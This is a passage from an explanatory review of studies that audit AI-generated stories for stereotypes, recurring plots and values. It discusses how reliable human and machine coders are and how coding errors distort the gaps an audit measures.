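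All of the raters lived in Britain, and nearly 90% were White. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound, because British raters may not recognise a stereotype that is offensive in India or Ukraine. The raters probably did miss some associations this way, but people elsewhere might also find some of the flagged ones harmless, so the 15% is best read as the judgment of raters in Britain.

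### How the stereotypes change with the language

About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. In several languages spoken in poorer countries, they linked rural life with illiteracy. A few stereotypes appeared in every language, including the association of women with office support jobs.

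The sets of harmful associations in French, Italian and Dutch overlapped strongly, although Dutch belongs to a different language family from the other two. Those in Spanish and Portuguese overlapped less. That overlap probably arises because models set stories in both languages mainly in Latin America. This suggests that the language of a prompt leads a model to write about a particular place and reproduce the prejudices common there.

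The researchers tested this idea by listing, for each language, the identities typical of its speakers and the protected minorities among them, then comparing each language with the others. Where the differences were significant, models mostly produced fewer harmful associations about the typical group in its own language and more about the local minorities. Christians were the main exception, with more harmful associations in the languages where they are the majority.

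Some of the differences between languages may be smaller than they look, because each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language. An association can easily pass the tests in French and narrowly fail them in Spanish even if the underlying rates are the same. The overlap between neighbouring languages is better evidence, since it is unlikely to arise by chance. An audit in English alone still cannot establish that a model is fair in Hindi.

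### Can models recognise their own stereotypes?

The researchers also asked the 23 models to rate the same 1,580 associations for harm, three times each. The models' average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.62 and were only about 0.1 points lower overall. The models can therefore broadly identify which associations people object to, but they still produced them in their stories.

The models were slightly stricter than people about gender stereotypes, but more lenient about stereotypes involving age, religion, education, employment, income or immigration, by 0.13 to 0.31 points on a five-point scale. These gaps are small, but education, employment and income are also among the attributes with the most harmful associations. A company that relied on a model to screen its own stories would therefore get the most lenient judgements on some of the attributes that most need screening.

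Six of the seven authors work for Giskard, which sells AI testing. The company has an interest in showing that every model has problems that well-known benchmarks miss. It has published the stories, the ratings and the code, so other researchers can check the results or repeat the ratings with people from another country.

### Attempts at correction

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *StereoTales*, telling models to avoid stereotypes worked better than asking for diverse characters, and it reduced the number of harmful associations as well as the total number of associations.

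One possible reason is that asking for diversity changes who appears in the stories, while the audit measures which attributes go together. A model could write about more farmers, widows and immigrants and still make the farmers illiterate. The ban on stereotypes may have worked just by making characters vaguer, since a story that doesn't mention a farmer's schooling cannot add to the link between farming and illiteracy.

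A more elaborate method is to ask the model to explain its own bias. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. They first asked each model for 24 very short stories about professionals in one of 25 fields, such as management or healthcare, with a gender and an ethnicity for each character. They counted the characters by gender and ethnicity, showed the model the totals and asked it to explain them. Then they asked for 24 new stories with equal and balanced proportions and told the model to take its explanation into account. For comparison, they tried a plain request for balance with no explanation.

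The target was half women and half men, with a quarter of the characters from each of four broad ethnic groups. The table gives the share of the 25 fields in which a model wrote exactly twelve women and twelve men:

| Model | No request | Request for balance | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

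The explanation helped only Claude. The other two models did better with the plain request, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse with the explanation than with no request at all. There was little imbalance to correct, since women made up 51.5% of each model's characters before any request for balance.

Ethnicity was further from an even split. Without a request for balance, the models wrote too many Asian and Pacific Islander characters and too few African and Latino ones. White characters were usually the second most common group. This is very different from the White majority that Shieh and colleagues found, probably because these prompts told the models to give every character an ethnicity. With the explanations, GPT-4 Turbo's distance from the target fell from 23.5% to 20.3%, so about a fifth of its characters would still have had to change group to reach an even split.

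The method's results look best for combinations of ethnicity and gender, such as African women or Latino men, where all three models came significantly closer to the target than with the plain request. But the prompt with the explanation also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", and the plain request did not. This measure tests that same balance, so the added wording could account for some or all of the gain.

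The explanations also probably do not describe what happened inside the models. Claude's explanation for its stories on management was the prevalence of White and Asian managers in Western media, while Llama's was that it might have been correcting a historical imbalance. Dimgba and colleagues treat such answers only as text that reveals recurring associations, not as evidence of real reasoning. An untrue explanation could still improve a prompt, for instance by naming groups that the stories had underrepresented.

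Balance is also much easier to achieve in a batch of 24 stories than in ordinary use. The earlier stories are in the model's context, so it can make the next character a Latino woman if there has not been one yet. Someone who wants a bedtime story asks for only one, and the model has no record of the heroes it gave other users. To balance characters across users, it would have to vary its choices at random in the right proportions, and the study did not test whether explanations help with that. The study also did not test roles. Every main character was a professional, so a model could have met all the targets and still named every patient, trainee and client Maria.

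## What values do the plots carry?

A model could give every group of people equal roles and still end all its stories the same way. To find out what gets rewarded in the stories, researchers look at which conflicts arise, how they end and whether the narrator states a lesson.

### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They made the same request for 235 other countries and territories and collected 50 stories for each of the 236, or 11,800 in all.

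In the typical American story, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city. The town is in trouble, for example because people are leaving or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives and she stays. In a story for Ghana, young villagers are too absorbed in their smartphones to care about tradition until the hero organises a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. In many of the Norwegian stories, a forest spirit warns a young woman that her village and nature are out of balance, and she brings the villagers together to put it right.

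Rettberg and Wigers conclude that the stories put stability above change and tradition above growth. They point out that Norway's best-known folktales are almost the opposite. Askeladden, the Ash Lad, leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half a kingdom, and he never thinks of going back.

The plots mostly avoid serious conflict. Characters in the Palestinian stories "stand together" and "fight for justice", but the researchers found no words such as "gun" or "kill". In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, and after years of protest a peace agreement lets them go home. The Israeli stories keep the war in the background, and the opponents are people such as a developer who wants to build a resort on an olive grove. There are exceptions, such as a Palestinian story in which soldiers with batons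 attack a group of young men and the conflict remains unresolved.

The stories run to almost 20 million words, so the researchers used word counts to decide where to look. They compared the most frequent words across countries and noticed, for example, that "stand" was unusually common in the Palestinian stories. Because counts don't show how a word is used, they also drew word trees, diagrams that branch into the phrases that follow a word. In the Palestinian stories, "stand" was followed by "firm", "strong" and "against", while in the Norwegian ones it mostly described where someone was. Rettberg then closely read the stories for Norway, the United States, Palestine and Israel, along with samples from many other countries. After about ten stories per country, she found that the same content kept recurring.

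This method can reveal a pattern but is poorly suited to measuring it. The researchers do not count how many of the 11,800 stories follow the plot, and they have no agreement score because one person did most of the reading. Ten stories are also too few to reliably reveal less common plots. If 5% of a country's stories had a completely different plot, a reader would have a 60% chance of seeing none of them in the first ten.

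Results from one small model may not hold for others, and the prompt's wording may have led the model to write about tradition. "A Norwegian story" can mean a story typical of Norway, which suggests fjords and folklore more than "a story about two friends" does. The word "potential" in the prompt also affected the output. Without it, the model often summarised existing novels in early tests and usually wrote in the country's own language in later ones. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt made the stories so similar. A simple first check would be to count the homecomings and festivals in the 50 stories they generated with no nationality in the prompt.

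### 304 questions about every story

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used machine coders to compare newer models with human authors. They took 10,272 published short stories and had a model write a prompt that could have produced each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt. Including the originals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging 4,753 words.

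The researchers drew their measures from the stories instead of choosing them in advance. They had another model, GPT-5.1, turn stories into templates with fields for things like a character's motives and the chain of causes in the plot. The templates left out most of the wording so that later comparisons would concern the narrative. For 100 of the prompts, GPT-5.1 compared the templates of all six versions, noted where the writers differed, and used these notes to propose multiple-choice questions, such as whether the hero's choices or outside events resolve the plot. The researchers merged near-duplicates, which reduced 408 questions to 304. Gemini 3 Flash then read the full text of every story and answered all the questions about it.

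To test whether narrative alone separates human from AI stories, the researchers dropped 47 questions about style and trained a classifier on the answers to the other 257. On new stories, it reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%, which is the average of its F1 scores for human and AI stories. The F1 score for human stories combines the share of stories labelled "human" that really are human with the share of human stories the classifier finds, and the score for AI stories is calculated the same way. The classifier did noticeably worse on human stories (about 89%) than on AI stories (about 98%).

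A high score does not show that the models and the authors hold different values. One of the strongest signs of an AI story was that it described smells (82% of AI stories, compared with 57% of human ones). These are the differences that bear on values:

| | Human authors | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moralising (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| Weight given to moral or philosophical questions (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 3.68 |
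| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Hero's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Plot ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Hero's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |

Heroes in the models' stories decide the outcome more often than heroes in the published stories, but that outcome is also more often a change in what the hero thinks or feels. A story in which a woman chooses to forgive her dead father would count as both. The generated stories more often reward characters for coming to terms with something, and they more often make clear whether the hero acted well.

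The models differed in some ways that the averages don't show. Events escalated least in Claude's stories, and 62% of its stories respectfully continued literary tradition, compared with 39% to 56% for the other writers, including humans. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings but set 88% of its stories in bleak and oppressive places.

Part of the moralising may come from the prompts. Each prompt preserved the original story's "thematic direction", so the models were given the theme as an instruction, while the human author only had it in mind. A writer who is told the theme is more likely to state it. The prompts are a less convincing explanation for the larger role of the hero's choices. The researchers kept a feature on their main list only if it clearly separated human stories from those of all five models, so values that models and human authors share would not appear there.

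To check Gemini's coding, two people each answered a total of 240 questions about 12 stories. Gemini agreed with one person at a kappa of 0.91 and with the other at 0.77, which average to the published 0.84. The two people agreed with each other at 0.74, less than Gemini agreed with either of them. The coding used 304 different questions, so at least 64 went unchecked, and none could have been checked on more than 12 stories. If Gemini overrated moralising in AI stories, this check could easily have missed it.

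Russell and colleagues put the cost at $4,400, with about $2,800 for writing the stories and $1,600 for Gemini's answers. Those two items add up to the total, so it seems to exclude GPT-5.1's work on the templates and questions and any payment to the human coders. An auditor who reused the published questions could skip the discovery stage and, at those prices, would pay under three cents per story for the coding.

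### Who gets on with whom

Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, measured the relationships between characters. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash write about 250 science-fiction stories each and compared the results with human-written science fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books.

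They turned each story into a signed network, in which each character is a point and each link between characters is positive or negative. Their software cut the story into about 100 passages, and a classifier labelled each passage's mood as positive or negative. The software linked two characters if their names appeared in the same passage, and gave the link the sign of the average mood across all the passages they shared. For example, two shipmates who share two cheerful passages and one equally grim one get a positive link.

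A network's average link ranges from −1, where all links are negative, to 1, where all are positive. It was −0.06 for the human stories, between 0.24 and 0.37 for three of the models and 0.66 for GPT-4o. About 47% of the links in a typical human story were therefore positive, compared with 62% for GPT-4o mini and 83% for GPT-4o. The models' positive links also formed tighter groups, in which two characters with a friend in common were usually friends themselves. In the human stories, negative links clustered more than positive ones. Nonaka and Perry conclude that the models favour close, friendly groups and avoid dramatic conflict.

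But the mood of a passage is a crude guide to a relationship. Two sisters who comfort each other at a funeral would probably get a negative link, and two rivals who exchange compliments at a ball a positive one. The method also records characters only when the text names them, and the researchers noticed that the models repeat names where human authors write "he" or "she". This repetition makes the models' networks look denser, though it should have less effect on the share of positive links. The prompt required ten chapters and 19 characters, a large cast for about 8,000 words. A crew of 19 on a shared mission may get along for reasons that would not apply to a story about a divorce.

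### Do models choose the stories they write?

A model may write a certain plot because it is easy to write, not because the model prefers it. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, tried to separate preference from ability by having models choose story constraints instead of writing stories. They prepared 200 one-sentence constraints, 50 each on events, characters, setting and style. In the main version of the task, the model saw all 200 in random order, picked 20 and justified each choice. Six models completed 8,820 runs across five versions.

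The models picked style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints. A typical selection of 20 included about seven style constraints and four event constraints. To test whether the models were picking what was easiest, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 which constraints would be easiest to carry out and, separately, which would make the best story. It chose style constraints 11% less often when asked about ease, so ease alone does not explain the preference.

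The choices of events have more to do with values. Ten of the constraints describe a character changing course in life, and four of those changes are positive. The models chose the positive ones about twice as often as they would have by picking at random. In one of the four, a character returns home after years abroad in search of the peace they once knew, which is close to the plot that Rettberg and Wigers found. But in another, a character lets go of old attachments. The published result pools all four, so it does not show whether the models prefer homecomings or just positive changes of any kind.

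Some of the models' choices match what models write. The most popular kind of event was a change in what a character knows or believes, and many StoryScope plots end in inner understanding. But the models picked modern cities 3.7 times as often as expected and the distant past only 0.17 times as often, whereas gpt-4o-mini's stories were full of villages and heritage. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Still, this mismatch and the weak link between short-answer tests and longer texts are both reasons to doubt that choosing and writing reveal the same preferences.

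Jung and colleagues acknowledge the need to test whether a model's choices of constraints carry over to the stories it writes. The same model could choose constraints for a premise and, in a separate conversation, write a story from that premise alone. Readers who had not seen its choices would then code the story using the same categories.

### From a recurring plot to a value

Describing the homecoming plot as a preference for stability is an interpretation. In Schwartz's scheme, reviving old dances fits tradition, helping one's neighbours fits benevolence, and restoring the balance between a village and its forest fits universalism, which includes protecting nature. The plot also involves considerable change when a dying town comes back to life. A machine coder can state a story's moral in a sentence, but the lessons people draw depend partly on the narratives familiar in their culture,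 according to research that Wu and Piper cite.

Even if readers agreed that these stories reward tradition, the model might be following the conventions of a genre. The American plot closely resembles that of Hallmark channel films, minus the romance. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 of these films, in which 40% of the heroes return to the small town where they grew up. Models also write fights when they are typical of the genre. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of Chinese fiction, DeepSeek wrote five continuations of an opening about a character with amnesia. All five had rising conflict and a newly gained power or token, followed by a battle. Human authors who followed the same kind of plot included a wider range of events. Genre can therefore explain which plot a model follows, but not why it follows that plot so closely or why gpt-4o-mini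 chose a sentimental genre when the prompt named none.

The prompt affects which plot appears. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five minimal requests, such as "Write a story", to collect 20,000 stories from four models. More than half contained the word "lighthouse", and 56% of Claude Haiku 4.5's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Festivals may therefore result from asking for a national story, although the models also differed.

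But the prompt does not explain how similar the stories are. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) gave ten models 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write stories on a given idea. They then used software, which they had checked against human judgements, to decide which of two stories was more similar to a third. When the third story came from a model, a human story was the more similar one in only 9% to 17% of the comparisons that included one. Showing the models the earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible barely increased variety. Among three versions of a small model, raising the temperature increased variety only in the version with the least training on human preferences.

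Repetition is weak evidence of a value, since lighthouses also recur in the stories and nobody would conclude that the models value them. Hamilton and Mimno traced the motif through the public training data of one model, OLMo 3, using 11 recurring words, including "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias". Only 3.9% of the stories in its later training contained any of these words, compared with 88% of the stories in the whole experiment. The words were more common in the stages that teach a model which answers to prefer (8% to 11% of stories) than in the stage that gives it examples to imitate (3%). A small set of examples can apparently have a large effect on what a model writes, and plots about a festival that reunites a village could have spread in the same way.

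Length limits are a weaker explanation. A 1,500-word story has little room for a war and suits a single problem with a quick solution, but the human stories in the Reddit comparison had only 200 to 300 words and still varied more than the models' stories. StoryScope's classifier also scored 93.2% on human and AI stories of similar length. That test covered the overall score and not each feature, so length could still affect some features. For example, Gemini's stories were about half as long as the human ones, which may be one reason they had tidy endings.

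There is better evidence that training makes stories milder. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave the openings of human stories to four versions of one OLMo model, saved at successive stages of training. The first version had only learned to predict text, and the later ones had also learned to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Because every version continued the same openings, differences between them could not come from the genre or the premise. A classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence. For stories from *The New Yorker*, these were the shares of sentences labelled as conflict or as neutral:

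| | Conflict | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 20% | 29% |
| First version | 47% | 13% |
| Final version | 7.5% | 45% |

The first version's stories were therefore far more heated than the human-written ones, and the final version's were far calmer. Emotionally charged sentences also became rarer between the first and last versions in three other model families. The request format may explain some of the change, since the first version continued a text while the later ones received an instruction. The labels also record only the emotion of single sentences, so they can miss a bitter conflict that is central to the plot if the narrator describes it calmly.

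Li and colleagues did not identify what in the training caused the change. Developers may have trained the model to avoid offence, or the people who rated its answers may have preferred conventional stories. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that filtering and safety training helped make the Palestinian and Israeli stories bland. However, the OpenAI document they cite describes the company's o-series reasoning models, which do not include gpt-4o-mini.

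Training of this kind is compatible with the model having a value, because it may be how the model acquired one. If a model learned to avoid conflict in general, it should also do so outside fiction, for instance by advising a user to make peace with a brother who stole from them. If it learned only that stories end with a reunion, its advice should be unaffected. None of these studies compared a model's stories with its advice.

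Auditors could also test for a preference for tradition within fiction by writing premises in which tradition is the problem. For example, a young woman might want to leave a village where the elders choose whom she marries. A model that merely follows the conventions of homecoming stories should let her leave. If characters kept returning to take part in village traditions, across many such premises and several models, a preference for tradition would be much harder to dismiss. There is a hint of this in the national stories, since in some of the Indian ones the hero sets out to leave the village for an education, and in many of those the hero comes back.

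## Do the measurements match what readers see?

Stories for daughters and sons can differ in vocabulary without a parent noticing any difference. In their audit of bedtime stories, published in November 2026, Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words and then checked the counts against human readers. They analysed 62,873 stories by 16 models. Each prompt specified a narrator (one of 12, such as a mother, an uncle or a family doctor), the country the family came from (one of 35) and whether the child was female or male.

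Stories for sons contained 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters. Ability words were 13% more common and assertiveness words 19% more common. When the researchers pooled the stories by narrator or by country, agency words were more common for sons and communion words for daughters in every group. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance between the two kinds of words shifted towards agency for sons, although in one model the shift was too small to be certain.

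The difference is small in any one story. Stories for daughters had 32.1 agency words per thousand words, and stories for sons had 34.9. If each story is 150 words long, that is one extra agency word every two or three stories. A parent could not detect that, but a child who hears a story every night might hear about 150 more agency words in a year. The count does not show whether those words make the boys in the stories more active.

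### What the word counts capture

Three people read 50 pairs of stories in full. Each pair had one story for a daughter and one for a son, with the same model, narrator and country. The readers scored which story showed more of a given quality, from −2 (much more in story A) to +2 (much more in story B). They agreed well, with alphas between 0.76 and 0.80 for agency, communion, ability and emphasis on family. The researchers then compared the median score for each pair with the difference in word counts.

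| Quality | Correlation between readers and word counts |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion was clearly above zero. With 50 pairs, the true correlation for agency could be anywhere from about zero to about 0.5. A score that combined agency and communion correlated with the readers' judgements at 0.49, but much of this may come from communion. Work and career could not be tested because the 100 stories contained only two matches for the word list.

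Disagreement between the readers can't explain the weak results, since they agreed about equally on all four qualities. A likelier cause is that the software counts words across the whole story, whoever they describe. Consider two invented sentences:

> The strong, fearless guards won every battle while Ravi hid in the kitchen.
>
> Asha tied her scarf to the mast, waited for the tide and floated the boat off the rocks.

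With a word list that includes "strong", "fearless" and "won", the first sentence would get a far higher agency score, although all three words describe the guards. The second sentence might contain no words from the list, although Asha solves the problem. Similarly, the agency words in a story for a son may describe a princess.

The readers were also told to consider all the relevant characters, so pooling characters can't be the whole explanation. But unlike a word count, a reader can give the hero's decision more weight than a guard's strength. Communion may be less affected because warmth is often mutual. A story full of words like "kind", "together" and "hugged" probably feels warm regardless of who hugs whom.

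The audit therefore shows convincingly that models use different vocabulary for sons and daughters, but not that they write more capable heroes for sons. Muthukumarana and colleagues similarly treat the results as differences in language, not as measurements of what the heroes do. They report how the readers' scores correlate with the word counts, but not whether the readers found more agency in the sons' stories on average. Comparing the average scores, which they could do with the ratings they already have, would be a small but direct test, since there could be a real average difference even with a weak correlation within pairs.

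### Reading what a story implies

Fiction often shows a quality without naming it, as with Asha and the boat. Language models might detect such qualities better than word lists do because they can use the whole story. Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, tested this with 2,000 short stories written by GPT and Claude models. Their instructions set each character's intellect, appearance and power to low, neutral or high, and told the models not to use words that state these qualities outright, such as "clever", "beautiful" and "powerful". The researchers then used Google's Gemini to infer the settings from each story.

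The researchers tried three versions of their method, LIIPA ("LLMs for Inferring Implicit Portrayal for Character Analysis"). In LIIPA-direct, Gemini reads the whole story and classifies the character directly. In LIIPA-story, Gemini reads the whole story and lists words that describe the character, then GPT-4 classifies the character from that list without seeing the story. In LIIPA-sentence, Gemini compiles the list from individual sentences.

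LIIPA-direct was the most accurate, followed by LIIPA-story and LIIPA-sentence. All three beat a method based on COMET, an older program that infers a character's traits from simple sentences. The versions that used the whole story handled larger casts better, though their accuracy fell as stories got longer. People helped check that the stories followed the instructions, but "accuracy" here means recovering an instruction, which may differ from what a fresh reader would see.

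The original stories did not reveal the characters' gender, race, religion or politics. To test fairness, the researchers had a model add these details and then classified the characters again. LIIPA-direct's accuracy in classifying power fell by about 6% when the character was made a woman, but did not fall when the character was made a man. Across all the added identities, the most common new mistake was to classify a low portrayal as neutral. An audit that used LIIPA-direct to find powerless characters would therefore miss some of them, and might miss more of the women.

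Jaipersaud and colleagues measured unfairness by how much accuracy varied between groups, such as men and women. LIIPA-direct was the most accurate version but also the least fair, and LIIPA-sentence was the reverse. This may be because a word list gives GPT-4 little information about the character's identity but also leaves out much of the useful context. For an audit that compares groups, a less accurate coder can be the better choice if its errors are spread evenly across them.

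### When machine coders agree with people

The daughter and son study also tested a machine coder, GPT Astra-6, on the same 50 pairs and criteria as the human readers. It agreed poorly with them (kappas between 0.18 and 0.36), even though this version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Other projects report much better results, such as a kappa of 0.84 in the study by Russell and colleagues and 86.5% agreement in *StereoTales*.

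Those two projects used questions with a fixed list of answers, and many of the answers are stated or nearly stated in the text, such as whether the narrator says "I" or what job the hero has. The bedtime-story judge had to compare two whole stories and decide whether one was slightly or much warmer. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains all of it.

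*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), a study of gender stereotypes, reports that three readers reached substantial agreement on 50 pairs of stories in English and 50 in Hindi. So the stories can contain enough evidence for a comparison, and GPT Astra-6, the judge, either interpreted that evidence differently or used the scale differently. If it ranked the pairs as people did but gave a score of 2 where they gave a 1, kappa would be low even though the judge was picking up the right differences. The study reports only kappa for the judge, and a correlation would help distinguish these possibilities.

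Closed questions can also be hard for people when choosing from a short list of answers takes interpretation. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three readers marked the stages of each story's plot without knowing whether a person or a model had written the story. They reached only fair to moderate agreement, and often disagreed about whether a story began in a settled state or in the middle of a disruption.

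The way researchers check a coder affects the result too. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), the checkers did not know which system had written a story or which model had judged it, but they saw the model's judgement and decided whether the text supported it. This method can reveal unfounded judgements, but not what the model overlooked. Checkers may also accept a reasonable judgement when they would have reached a different one on their own.

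Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) tested software that decides whether a prompt already settles some feature of the story, such as its point of view. The software matched the author's judgement in every case it rated clearly irrelevant, but in only 62% of borderline cases. Its overall accuracy was 82% in a sample with equal numbers of high, borderline and low scores, and would have been higher with more easy cases.

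Pooling many different questions can inflate a coder's kappa. The figures from Russell and colleagues imply chance agreement of only about 11%, whereas chance usually produces at least 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question. If chance agreement were 40%, their kappa would be 0.76 instead of 0.84. That is still far above anything the bedtime-story judge achieved, so the difference between the projects is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

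### Two coders, two sets of values

A study of story morals shows that yes-or-no questions do not guarantee similar answers. Wu and Piper translated Wikipedia summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, which gave 588 human morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 196 each.

The same two models then coded each moral for whether it involved each of Schwartz's ten values. They gave the same answer 85.3% of the time, but their totals differed greatly. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8%. The table shows how often each model found each of three values.

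| Value | Human morals, coded by GPT-4o | Human morals, coded by Gemini | GPT-4o's morals, coded by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's morals, coded by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17% | 65% | 45% | 73% |
| Self-direction | 16% | 42% | 43% | 65% |
| Tradition | 1% | 11% | 1% | 3% |

Across all the values and morals, Gemini answered yes to about 26% of the questions and GPT-4o to about 11%. This 15-point difference is as large as their total rate of disagreement, so nearly every disagreement must have been a yes from Gemini and a no from GPT-4o. The two coders largely agreed on which values were common and which were rare (a rank correlation of 0.87), but Gemini marked a value as present on much less evidence.

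An audit's conclusions would depend on which model coded the morals. When GPT-4o was the coder, security appeared 28 percentage points more often in GPT-4o's morals than in human ones. When Gemini was the coder, the gap was 8 points. The choice of coder can even reverse the direction of a difference. Tradition was more common in Gemini's morals than in human ones when GPT-4o coded them (3.1% against 1.2%), but less common when Gemini did (7.7% against 11.1%). The GPT-4o result for tradition involves only about 13 morals, so it could easily be chance, but a researcher with one coder would not have known to question it. Nobody coded the values by hand, so the study can't show which coder was closer to human judgement.

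A further problem is that the two models' morals varied less from one language to another than people's did. For a Dutch novel about a detective, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages, while people wrote that even an old hand can make a mistake, that you should trust your gut, or that not all truths are good to reveal. Yet on average, the models' morals were closer in meaning to a person's moral than two people's morals were to each other, and readers in a survey usually preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones.

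Most readers may accept the morals a machine coder assigns to stories, even if those morals vary less than the ones readers would write themselves. An audit that counts the coder's morals could therefore make generated plots seem more alike than readers find them, because some of the similarity comes from the coder.

### What summaries leave out

Some auditors may have a model summarise long stories before anyone codes them, and the summaries could change the evidence further. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) studied this using interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. Distortions are easier to recognise in summaries of real lives than in summaries of fiction. Three small open models summarised each interview five times and listed the person's core values.

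Some summaries badly changed the meaning. One man described early success at school and then an addiction connected with his family, and a model wrote that his entire life had revolved around addiction. A Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a model summarized this as "hatred for white people". Other summaries left out a brother's death and a woman's account of sexual abuse in childhood.

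The researchers used software to compare the language of the summaries with that of the interviews. Language about competence increased most in the summaries of white men's lives, and language about warmth increased in all three models' summaries of Black men's lives. In a separate test, the researchers told the models each person's race and gender. Self-awareness or personal growth then appeared less often among the values listed for Black men.

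Three psychology students who knew the interviews well also read eight of them in full and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of the ratings for Black interviewees and in none for white ones. They also found more gender stereotypes about men than about women. But their ratings did not always match the software's measurements. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, the students rated the portrayals of Black interviewees as less warm than those of white ones, although the software had measured extra warmth in that model's summaries of Black men.

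The study used only eight interviews, two from each combination of race and gender, and the students agreed only moderately with each other (an average kappa of 0.44). It also used small models, because the interviews were confidential and had to stay on secure computers. It compared the models' summaries with the interviews but not with summaries written by people, who also leave things out. For an audit, it is safest to have coders read the full story, which is practical for a bedtime story and possible even for the long ones that Russell and colleagues used.

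Subbiah and colleagues suggest that researchers publish a "positionality portrait" of any model they use to interpret texts, a profile of how its summaries shift for different groups. The idea comes from statements in which social scientists explain how their background may affect their interpretations. When a model codes texts, such a profile would help readers see which comparisons to distrust.

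### How coding errors change a gap

The effect of a coder's errors on an audit depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the coder catches, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly rejects. Suppose the question is whether the hero solves the story's central problem. The share of stories in which the coder says yes is:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

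In the audit of ageing by Sojib and colleagues, 57% of younger heroes and 46% of older ones solved the problem, a gap of 11 points. Suppose these were the true shares and the coder had a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. The measured shares would then be 54.9% and 47.2%, a gap of 7.7 points. When the coder's error rates are the same in both groups, every gap shrinks by the same factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap, an audit would need about 660 stories per group instead of 320.

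Errors can create a false difference between groups if their rates differ between the groups, while equal error rates can only hide a real one. Suppose that half the heroes in each group solve the problem and that specificity is 85% throughout, but that the coder correctly identifies 90% of the younger heroes' successes and only 80% of the older heroes'. This could happen if it tended to credit a grandmother's success to the grandson who drove her to the bank. The coder would report success rates of 52.5% for younger heroes and 47.5% for older ones, a false gap of 5 points. Adding more stories would only make that gap look more certain.

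A coder can be equally accurate for two groups and still report a false difference between them. Suppose the pattern occurs in half the stories about younger heroes and half the stories about older ones. If the coder has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for younger heroes, and 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for older ones, it is right 85% of the time in both groups but reports rates of 55% and 45%. A fairness test that compares only accuracy, like the one for LIIPA, would miss this error. Auditors need both sensitivity and specificity for each group.

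Rare events cause a different problem, because false reports can outnumber true ones. If only 5% of heroes die and both of the coder's rates are again 85%, the coder will report deaths in 18.5% of stories, and more than three quarters of those reports will be wrong. A coder should do much better than this at judging whether the hero dies, but might not at judging whether someone humiliates the hero.

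Auditors can reverse the calculation if they know the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the younger heroes, (0.549 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.7 equals 0.57, the true share. In practice, researchers must estimate sensitivity and specificity from stories that people have also coded, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity codes 30% of cases as yes. Getting a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide then takes about 200 human-coded cases, no matter how many cases the judge has coded.

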